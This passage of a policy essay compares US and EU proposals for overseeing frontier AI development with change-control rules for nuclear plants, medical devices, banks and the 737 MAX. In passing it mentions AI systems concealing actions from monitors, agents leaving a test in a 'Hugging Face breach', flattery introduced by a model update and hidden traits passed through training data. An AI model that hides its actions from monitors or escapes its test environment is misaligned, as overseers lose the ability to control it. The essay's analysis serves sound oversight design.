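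Between those reports, the verifier must act within seven days if it concludes that "material changes to a frontier model" or other new information have made an earlier finding invalid. This condition does not mention deployment, so a new training stage could meet it. But the seven days begin when the verifier reaches its conclusion, and the bill does not require the company to announce each change, so the verifier would have to know what to ask for. After a supplemental report, the company has seven days to reply to the verifier and 21 days to send its response to the Under Secretary, by which time it may have changed the model again.

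The verifier's independence depends largely on the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct. This limit makes the work easier to insure, but it means a careless verifier mainly risks losing its business.

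A verifier cannot order a company to fix anything, and the bill sets no penalty for leaving a recommended fix undone unless the company also breaks its own safety framework. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early. This criticism is fair because the bill's strongest power applies only when a catastrophe is imminent.

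The verifiers would also arrive late. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 30 June. Even if the first licence were issued that day, developers would have until the end of June 2028 to hire a verifier. At its recent pace of one release every 25 days, Anthropic would have about 22 release days between the bill becoming law and that deadline.

Incident reports could start sooner, and the bill improves on SB 53 in this respect. Losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody dies. The developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's on-call staff had such facts in late June, so their failure to see the alert's importance might not have delayed the deadline under this wording.

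### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The power would apply from the day the bill became law, before anyone had licensed a verifier.

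The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order must describe the source of the risk in reasonable detail and state what would end the restriction. It lasts at most 45 days.

The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the company can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the hearing takes place within the department that issued the order, and the Secretary may choose an officer to conduct it.

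To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for 90 days each, but must make a new finding for each renewal. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them before making a finding, so a Secretary can avoid this duty by never publishing any.

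The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must handle the case quickly and can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final order follows. The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models would have fitted well within that period, so Anthropic might still never have reached a judge under section 8. But it would have received a description of the danger, which Anthropic says the June letter did not contain.

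Congress would also have learned more. The Secretary must send four congressional committees a copy of every order within three days and report to them every six months on how the power is used. Under *Chadha*, the committees cannot cancel an order, but they can call the Secretary to a hearing while the order is still in force.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers any version of the model that the company makes by changing the weights, and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. A company could not escape a suspension by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Strangely, the bill deals carefully with training changes made after an emergency but poorly with those that might cause one.

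Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official restricted a model for that reason in any other way, a company could ask the court to declare the restriction unenforceable. This would stop a future administration from stretching the export rules to deal with such a risk.

However, the clause depends on the government's reason for acting. If officials restricted a model over a smaller danger, such as one that might cause $100 million in damage, section 8 would not apply and they could still try to use the export rules. Alleging a smaller danger would therefore free them from the deadlines and the hearing. A court might question the stated reason, but it would need evidence of the real one. Congress could fix this by covering every restriction based on a model's capabilities,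 whatever the size of the risk.

### Other ways to divide the power

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, keeps much more control for Congress. It starts with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if both houses pass a joint resolution approving it and the resolution becomes law. This satisfies *Chadha* but makes a new definition about as hard to pass as a new statute.

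The Energy Department would have broad access to the models the bill covers. It would run a testing programme, and developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of training on request. A company that took steps to start a large training run would already count as a developer, so officials could ask questions before the model was finished. Nobody could deploy a model without taking part, and the minimum fine would be $1 million a day. But the bill sets no passing score and requires no approval, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests.

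The Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That end date is valuable after *Slaughter* because lawmakers who disliked how a president used the programme could let it lapse, without having to pass a repeal that the president could veto.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, leaves far more to officials. The Homeland Security Secretary would rewrite the definitions of the companies and technology it covers every year. The initial definitions cover AI that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from it. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Secretary could order them to use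 it after a "covered incident".

Those incidents include a system concealing its actions from a monitor, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But they count only if they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, and the government could have replied that the agents had left the test. The bill also gives officials no power to order a shutdown before an incident.

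An order has no end date. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request is denied if the department does not answer within five days. A federal appeals court can then review the order. The department could also impose fines of up to $20 million a day after its own hearing. This power might not survive a legal challenge, because in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that agencies must go to court for certain civil penalties. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by having the Attorney General sue.

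Senator John Kennedy's separate Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of the kill switch. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause more delay. Paul's concern about breadth applies more strongly to a bill whose coverage officials can rewrite every year.

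Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model. No other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would register with the department but would need no licence and could certify themselves.

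The draft angered many people who work on AI safety. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that it would make a dangerous model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the wording of the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

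Bullock's objection is the more convincing of the two. A company that can choose any evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one, and a licence gives the evaluator something to lose. Going to court first is easier to defend, especially after Anthropic's experience in June. Judges sometimes issue temporary orders within a day, so this need not be slow. But the department would need convincing technical evidence at the start, when it may have only a verifier's warning that the company disputes.

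The European Union gives its lawmakers the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids in the United States. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 97 of the Act, the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months or withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes. Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to object.

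The threshold can therefore be raised or lowered without a new law, and lawmakers can block a change. But they cannot veto the Commission's guidelines, which contain its view of when a model's lifecycle begins and the one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Those passages matter more than the threshold for changes made during development.

| Measure | Who can change which models it covers | Who can stop a model | What lawmakers can do afterwards |
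|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary, who can only raise thresholds | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 days and then 90 at a time | Receive each order within three days, or pass a new law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Secretary proposes; a joint resolution must approve | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | Reject a new definition, or let the programme end after seven years |
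| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary, every year | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident, with no end date | Receive a report, or pass a new law |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | The Commission | Block a new threshold, or withdraw the power to set one |

### Detailed statutes or wide discretion

Supporters of detailed statutes can point to how easily a new president ended Biden's reporting rule. Recent court decisions strengthen their case. Agency rules are easier to defend against a major questions challenge when a statute clearly authorizes them, and after *Loper Bright* a vague statute gives agencies less room to interpret it than before. *Slaughter* also weakens the argument for trusting independent experts, since an agency's leaders now mostly answer to the president. Important choices that Congress leaves to an agency can therefore change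 with the next election.

The main objection is that Congress would write the details badly or fail to update them. If it had listed the risky kinds of training change in 2024, it would almost certainly not have included training on number lists written by a model with a hidden trait, because researchers first reported in 2025 that this can pass on the trait. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Fathom has an interest in this argument because it promotes the main alternative, but the history of the 10^26 threshold supports his point. Biden's order, SB 53 and both the FRONTIER and Hawley-Blumenthal bills all use that threshold, although developers' methods have changed a great deal since 2023.

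Wide discretion lets officials respond to new findings, but not necessarily quickly. Caputo describes a trap in which agencies gain the expertise they need to deal with complex technology, and courts, lawmakers and the public can then no longer follow what they do. Each attempt to restore control adds procedure, which slows agencies down. Caputo thinks the Supreme Court's recent decisions make government easier to hold to account but less capable, just when advanced AI requires it to be more capable.

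Officials can avoid most of this procedure by issuing emergency orders, which is how the June suspension happened so fast. A government that finds rules too slow may come to rely on orders, but an order usually deals with one company's finished model, so it is poorly suited to deciding how to sort hundreds of training changes a week.

The choice is easier if Congress separates questions of principle from technical ones. Whether the law covers training changes at all is a question of principle, and so is whether a company must give notice, submit to review or get approval. The answers determine how much power the state has over an industry, and courts will look for what Congress decided. The FRONTIER Act's definition is weak because it doesn't make clear whether training changes count and leaves an official to decide. An agency can revisit technical questions every year, such as which reward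 changes are risky and what rise in a hacking score should trigger a report.

Congress could keep some control over those technical choices without the legislative veto it lost in *Chadha*. A statute could let an agency's new definition take effect immediately and expire after two years unless Congress enacted it. The agency could then cover dangerous models without waiting for a vote, as it would have to under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and lawmakers could let a definition they disliked expire. Congress might also forget to renew a good definition. The old one would then return, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have kept the old one in place from the start, until Congress voted.

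*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another route, a draft bill that Senate negotiators were working on in September. It would place a general duty of care on AI companies and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. The duty of care would cover training changes without listing them, because a careless change to a reward signal could breach it. But companies would learn what the duty required only as regulators and courts decided cases, and the models in those cases might be years old by then.

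### The new Congress and the veto

The November 2026 elections improved the chances of a law, though less than the results suggest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by refusing to end debate. An AI bill backed by every Democrat would therefore still need four Republican votes.

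The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable, because Hawley, Kennedy and other Republican senators already favour action. Overriding a veto is much harder, because it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A united Democratic party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win that many votes at the present level of concern, unless its supporters weakened it so much that it was of little use.

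Trump might not veto every AI bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in mid-September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and mocked industry leaders for requesting regulation. Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, which acknowledges that its steps might one day become law. He would find it awkward to veto a bill requiring the accord's internal controls and outside audits. He would be more likely to object to a power to suspend training, or to section 8's exclusivity clause, because that clause limits the president himself.

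Bills expire with the old Congress in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit requirements would cover changes in the development process that the July version mostly misses. Trahan could also use the rewrite to mention training in the definition of a substantial modification.

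Congress can take several steps without the president's agreement. Committees can hold hearings and subpoena documents, and many Democrats have promised to do so. Wiblin suggests asking companies under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left any embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Committees could also ask the executive branch for the unpublished testing framework, and ask Commerce officials what evidence they had when they suspended Anthropic's models.

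Hearings would suit this subject well because much of the uncertainty is about facts that companies already have. A committee could demand a company's records of its training changes and compare them with the system card. It would need staff who could understand the records, and companies would resist handing over trade secrets. It is also unclear who would do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

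Opponents of a president also often put their demands into must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill and the laws that fund the government, because the president cannot easily veto them. Wiblin's first choice of demand is proper funding for CAISI. This would let CAISI test more of the models that companies offer, though it would still depend on their consent.

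## How other industries review changes

Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and banks have sorted changes by importance for decades, and people writing rules for changes to AI models can borrow from their approach. These regulators let companies make most changes themselves and require approval for a few. Their rules mainly cover changes to something the regulator has already accepted. The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer comparison for AI, because Boeing changed the plane's flight-control software during development, while the regulator was still reviewing the aircraft.

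### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant runs under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its operator maintains a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it could suffer, and the calculations showing that its safety systems would cope. The rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, published as the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the operator change the plant without the NRC's consent on two conditions. The change must not alter the technical specifications in the licence, and the operator must be able to answer no to eight questions:

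1. Would an accident in the report become more than minimally more frequent?
2. Would equipment important to safety become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
3. Would the consequences of an accident in the report become more than minimally worse?
4. Would the consequences of an equipment malfunction become more than minimally worse?
5. Could a type of accident happen that the report does not cover?
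6. Could important equipment malfunction with a result that the report does not cover?
7. Would the change exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material?
8. Would the operator depart from the method of calculation that the report uses to show the plant is safe?

After a single yes, the operator must apply for a licence amendment and wait for it.

Suppose an operator fits new digital controllers to two backup pumps. Each controller is more reliable than the old one, so the answer to the second question is no. But both controllers run the same software, so one bug could stop both pumps at once. If the safety report assumed that only one pump would fail at a time, the answer to the sixth question is yes.

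The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wrote guidance that defines "minimal" numerically, and the NRC endorsed it in 2000. For radiation doses, an increase is minimal if it is no more than 10% of the gap between the dose currently calculated for an accident and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 50 units and the limit is 300, the operator can accept an increase of up to 25. The total dose also can't exceed a separate, lower guideline for each type of accident.

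In practice the operator first screens each change to see whether it affects anything in the safety report, and answers the eight questions only if it does. It must keep a written explanation of why each evaluated change needed no amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It must also keep records of changes to the plant itself for as long as the licence lasts. NRC inspectors periodically read a sample of the evaluations and a sample of the screened-out changes. The second sample matters most for checking the screening, because a change wrongly screened out never gets an evaluation.

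### Millstone and San Onofre

The questions are useful only if the safety report matches the plant. In the 1990s the NRC discovered that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had handled its spent fuel for years in ways its safety report did not cover. All three reactors had stopped by spring 1996, and one never restarted. NRC staff (1997) concluded that the contents of safety reports and the control of changes were linked problems, despite the agency and the industry having more than 30 years of experience with the rule.

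The rule's older wording also covered too many changes. It required approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident, even slightly, which a strict reader could apply to almost anything. According to an NRC staff paper (1999), the commissioners directed that the new version allow "minimal" increases.

A later failure came from the decision about whether a change needed prior approval. Between 2009 and 2011 Southern California Edison installed redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant. It obtained an amendment for some related technical specifications, but decided under 10 CFR 50.59 that the redesign itself needed no prior approval. In January 2012, after about a year of operation, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspections found unexpected wear in more than 3,000 tubes, and the company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector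 general reported in 2014 that the agency's inspectors had looked at the company's evaluation in 2009 and missed chances to question it.

A full review might have missed the fault too. The manufacturer's computer program had underestimated the speed of the steam around the tubes, and a reviewer who accepted its results would have had little reason to worry. But if an application had been filed, specialists would have reviewed the redesign before the plant used it.

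### Medical devices with approved future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software before it goes on sale. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI software because manufacturers want to retrain it as they collect data. In 2019 the FDA proposed approving some changes in advance, through what are now called predetermined change control plans. Congress has since authorized these plans, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains.

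The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan list a limited number of specific changes and assess their benefits and risks. The plan should also contain a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set beforehand. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again if it follows the protocol.

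One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors the vital signs of patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained software passes only if false alarms fall significantly and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) is no more than a stated margin below the original's.

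The manufacturer collects the new data, keeps the test patients separate from the training data, and retrains the model. If the new version passes both tests, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users, files a record and releases it. If it fails either test, the manufacturer generally can't release it without a new application. Releasing it without one would usually make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized.

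In a second version of the example, the retrained model turns out to have an unplanned ability to predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contains no test for predictions, so it must submit a new application even though the model has improved.

### A real update and a small uptake

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made to Fibresolve under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, it uses the first version instead.

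The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version found 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The plan allowed the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse on either measure. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so it passed easily.

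The test shows that the update did no great harm, but the improvement could be due to chance. The test used the same 300 patients whose data had supported the first version's authorization, so the new version has not yet been tested on new cases. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The plan allows all of this, so the important decision is where to set the pass mark.

The FDA's review of a plan takes time, but the agency does it once for many changes. The record from the FDA (2025) for Fibresolve "with PCCP" shows an application received on 30 June 2025 and cleared on 7 November, 130 days later. (Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues instead date the plan to the device's original authorization.)

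Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 72% of those plans publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for, and the barriers to wider use have not been identified. Perhaps many manufacturers cannot say in advance what they will want to change.

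It is too early to tell whether devices with plans are safer. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of 950 AI devices authorized up to November 2024 were involved in 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorization. Few devices have plans, so these figures mostly describe devices without them.

### Three kinds of change to a bank's model

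Banks in the EU must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their loans. Large banks can use their own models to estimate that risk, with their supervisor's permission. A model that makes the loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital, so a bank has a reason to prefer model changes that lower the estimated risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes into three groups, partly by kind and partly by their effect on risk-weighted exposures, the total of a bank's loans adjusted for risk:

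| Change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| On a list of important changes, or cuts the bank's total by 1.5% or the model's own portfolio by 15% | Get permission |
| On a second list, or cuts the model's own portfolio by 5% | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Anything else | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, of which one model covers €8 billion. The bank changes the model, which reduces the €8 billion to €7 billion. The €1 billion reduction is 1% of the bank's total but 12.5% of the model's portfolio, so the bank must give two months' notice unless the change is on the first list. If the portfolio fell to €6.7 billion, a cut of about 16%, the bank would need permission. Only decreases count towards the percentages, because supervisors worry less about errors that make a bank hold too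 much capital.

The regulation also forbids a bank to split one important change into several small ones. If the bank is unsure which group a change belongs in, it must choose the stricter one. During the two months' notice, the supervisor can object that the bank has put the change in the wrong group.

### Approvals that took years

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes the technical standards behind these rules. Its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) acknowledges that the standards required permission for too many changes. Supervisors spent so much time on banks' requests that they had little left to investigate problems they had noticed themselves. Banks and industry groups told the EBA that some approvals had taken several years. While banks waited for permission to use corrected models, they kept using ones with known faults.

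In March 2026 the EBA proposed a shorter list. Many changes would need permission only if they crossed one of the percentage thresholds. The list would keep fundamental redesigns, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, whatever their effect on capital. The EBA considered relying on the percentages alone, but estimated that this would cut the number of changes needing permission by about 70%, which it thought was too much. It was also concerned that a redesign's effects might appear only at a different point in the business cycle, when it would be too late to review the change.

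The draft sensibly requires a bank to notify the supervisor before it makes its own checks on a model more lenient, for example by dropping a test or lowering a pass mark, but lets it report later if it makes them stricter.

Approved models could still be unsound. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the approved internal models of 65 large banks and found more than 5,800 shortcomings. Correcting them raised the banks' risk-weighted exposures by about €275 billion. Supervisors found many of the shortcomings by visiting banks and examining models in use, and a backlog of applications leaves supervisors less time for this kind of work.

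### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS activated only in steep, fast manoeuvres, when both the nose angle and the acceleration force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees.

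In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It removed the acceleration condition, so a single faulty sensor could activate the software, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. A bad sensor reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

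The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it lets selected Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It had too few engineers to do all the work itself, and Congress had encouraged delegation. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

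The inspector general also found that Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system that would operate only in rare conditions, so FAA staff gave it little attention. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA describing the change. FAA test pilots and other flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

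In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities similarly concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Boeing's documents did not assess MCAS as one complete system, and separate groups at the FAA received the information in fragments.

The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report was harsher. It described minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of the existing system, and a Boeing employee who worked on the FAA's behalf agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated duties said they had perceived undue pressure. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training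 group about the expanded range of conditions in which MCAS could operate. A jury later acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

The 737 MAX combined a technical mistake with two failures of review. Boeing classified a dangerous change as minor, and the FAA had no routine check that would have corrected the classification. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened three months later.

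In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical design features until the agency has examined the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within seconds.

### The company sorts first

These systems share a basic arrangement in which the company decides how important each change is, and the regulator concentrates on the important changes and checks whether the company classified the rest correctly.

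| Industry | Who sorts | How the regulator checks | A known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The operator, with eight questions | Inspectors read samples of evaluations and of screened-out changes | San Onofre: inspectors missed weaknesses in an evaluation |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer, by comparing the change with its approved plan | The FDA approves the plan and can act against deviations | Only 5.4% of recent AI devices have a plan |
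| EU banks | The bank, with lists and percentages | Two months to object to the bank's choice, plus inspections | Some approvals took years |
| Aircraft (737 MAX) | Boeing, including staff acting for the FAA | FAA engineers reviewed the parts they had kept | Key engineers never learned of the redesign |

Companies sort the changes themselves mostly because they know about each one first and have the staff. A regulator that did the sorting would need people to read every change, and the experience of the European Banking Authority (EBA) suggests that the backlog would grow quickly. The EBA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission both began with triggers that caught too many changes and later moved to loosen them. A new AI regulator should probably expect to revise its first list of triggers within a few years.

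The risk of this arrangement is that a company can put a change in the wrong category, either by honest mistake, as Southern California Edison may have done, or because a stricter category would cost it money, as at Boeing. Either way, the regulator sees a routine change or no change at all. It needs people who check the supposedly minor changes and have enough expertise to recognise one that is misclassified. Some regulators keep staff permanently on site for this reason, as the NRC does at nuclear plants and US bank supervisors do at the largest banks.

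### No safety report to compare with

The comparison with AI is weakest where the older systems depend on a known baseline. Five of the eight nuclear questions compare a change directly with accidents, malfunctions or methods that the safety report already covers. An AI developer can keep an old checkpoint but has no comparable account of everything that could go wrong with it. The EU's Code of Practice requires a Model Report that partly provides such an account, but a developer writes the full report only just before release.

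For example, nobody at OpenAI could have said whether the GPT-4o update had made flattery "more than minimally" more frequent, because the launch tests had never measured it. The questions about new types of accident and malfunction fit better. But often nobody knows the answers for a large new training stage, and if "don't know" counted as yes, most such stages would need approval.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that the risks of AI are broader and vaguer than those assessed for nuclear plants and new drugs, ranging from hacking to the manipulation of public opinion. Risk assessment for a nuclear plant concentrates on a specific set of events that could damage the reactor core, and drug trials measure health effects that researchers define beforehand. Karnofsky expects that rigorous methods for AI could take decades to develop,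 and prefers to start with rough rules and revise them often.

That is a good reason not to copy the nuclear questions word for word, but the argument has weakened somewhat since 2024. Karnofsky wrote mainly about hypothetical future systems and had no incidents to study. Regulators now have several, including the Hugging Face breach, and could use them to start a list of known accidents. Nuclear regulation is still adapting too. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the NRC accepts in a new guide that the eight questions may not readily apply to plants whose licences depend more heavily on calculated probabilities of accidents.

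### No agreed safety margin

The older systems can also measure how much of the safety margin a change uses up, because radiation doses have a limit and a bank's capital is a sum of money. An AI regulator could imitate the nuclear rule by setting a limit on a test score. Suppose the limit on a set of hacking tasks were 80%, and a model scored 30%. The remaining margin would be 50 points, and an increase of up to 5 points would count as minimal. A training stage that raised the score to 50% would therefore need approval.

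Officials could do the arithmetic, but they would have to guess where to set the limit. Engineers can calculate how much radiation would reach people near a nuclear plant in a given accident, but no one can calculate how many more attacks would succeed if a model scored 80% rather than 70%, because that also depends on the safeguards, the users and the targets' defences. A limit might still be useful as a tripwire, as long as officials did not treat it as a measurement of harm.

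Frequent changes would quickly use up even a well-chosen margin. If each change could use up 10% of the remaining margin without approval, ten changes could use up 65% of it (1 − 0.9^10). Nuclear operators seldom make ten changes that affect the same accident in a short time, but an AI developer could make ten such changes in a week. A rule for AI would therefore also need to set a fixed cap on the total and require comparison with a fixed earlier version. In the FDA's patient-monitor example, the manufacturer must already compare each retrained model with the original device. The EU's test for "similarly safe" models does not expressly require comparison with a fixed earlier version.

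### No time to wait

The waiting periods in these industries are too long for frontier AI development. The EU's two-month notice period for banks is more than four times as long as the K2 Team spent on post-training, and longer than the average interval between releases at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If AI developers sent officials a summary of changes every 24 months, as nuclear operators do, many of the models in it would already be retired. Approvals that took years, as some did for banks, would come too late to be useful.

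However, how long a company waits depends partly on how the rules sort changes. A nuclear operator that can answer no to all eight screening questions can make a change without waiting for approval. The FDA took 130 days to review Fibresolve and its plan for changes, but the manufacturer can then make any change listed in the plan as soon as that change passes the tests. Each separate request for approval slows a company down, so an AI regulator could require approval for only a handful of changes and rely on records and inspections for the rest.

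A predetermined plan would suit some parts of a frontier model quite well. For example, a developer might want to update a filter for dangerous biology questions every week so that it blocks fewer harmless ones. The regulator could approve a plan under which each new filter must block at least as many dangerous requests from a sealed test set as the original did, minus a small margin. The developer could then release updates that meet this standard without asking the regulator each time. The sealed set would need to be replaced regularly, because a developer that uses the same questions every week gradually learns what is in them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will guard against this.

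A plan would work badly for the main training of a general-purpose model. In the FDA's example, a single unplanned ability took an update outside the plan. Large models regularly acquire unplanned abilities, and developers want them to. Developers could rarely use their plans if every new ability required a new application, but exempting all new abilities would let the changes that most need review go ahead without it. The EU's exemption for planned changes to high-risk systems raises a similar question. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

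Retraining with the same recipe can produce both good and bad models. A device manufacturer partly avoids this problem by testing each new version before release. For developers that retrain automatically, perhaps for every customer, Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that lists the required score, the number of training runs, the number that fell short of that score, and an upper bound on the failure rate. A regulator could set the required score and the tolerable failure rate in a plan, and approve the recipe only if the upper bound were no higher than that rate.

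### Rules that need no baseline

Several of the older rules would work for AI almost unchanged, because they do not depend on a known design or a measured margin. A developer could write down why it treated each change as minor, and keep the explanation for as long as the model or its successors were in use. Regulators could bar it from splitting one change into several, and require it to choose the stricter category when in doubt. Inspectors could review a sample of the changes it called minor. All this would cost little compared with a training run if the explanations are short.

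The rules about tests would carry over to AI particularly well. A nuclear operator needs consent to depart from an approved method of evaluation, and under the EBA's draft, a bank would give notice before making its checks more lenient. Regulators could likewise require an AI developer to give notice before it drops a safety test, lowers a pass mark or turns off a monitor. To apply this rule, officials would only have to know whether someone had weakened a check, not predict what a model will do. A well-drafted version would have covered the missing monitors in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

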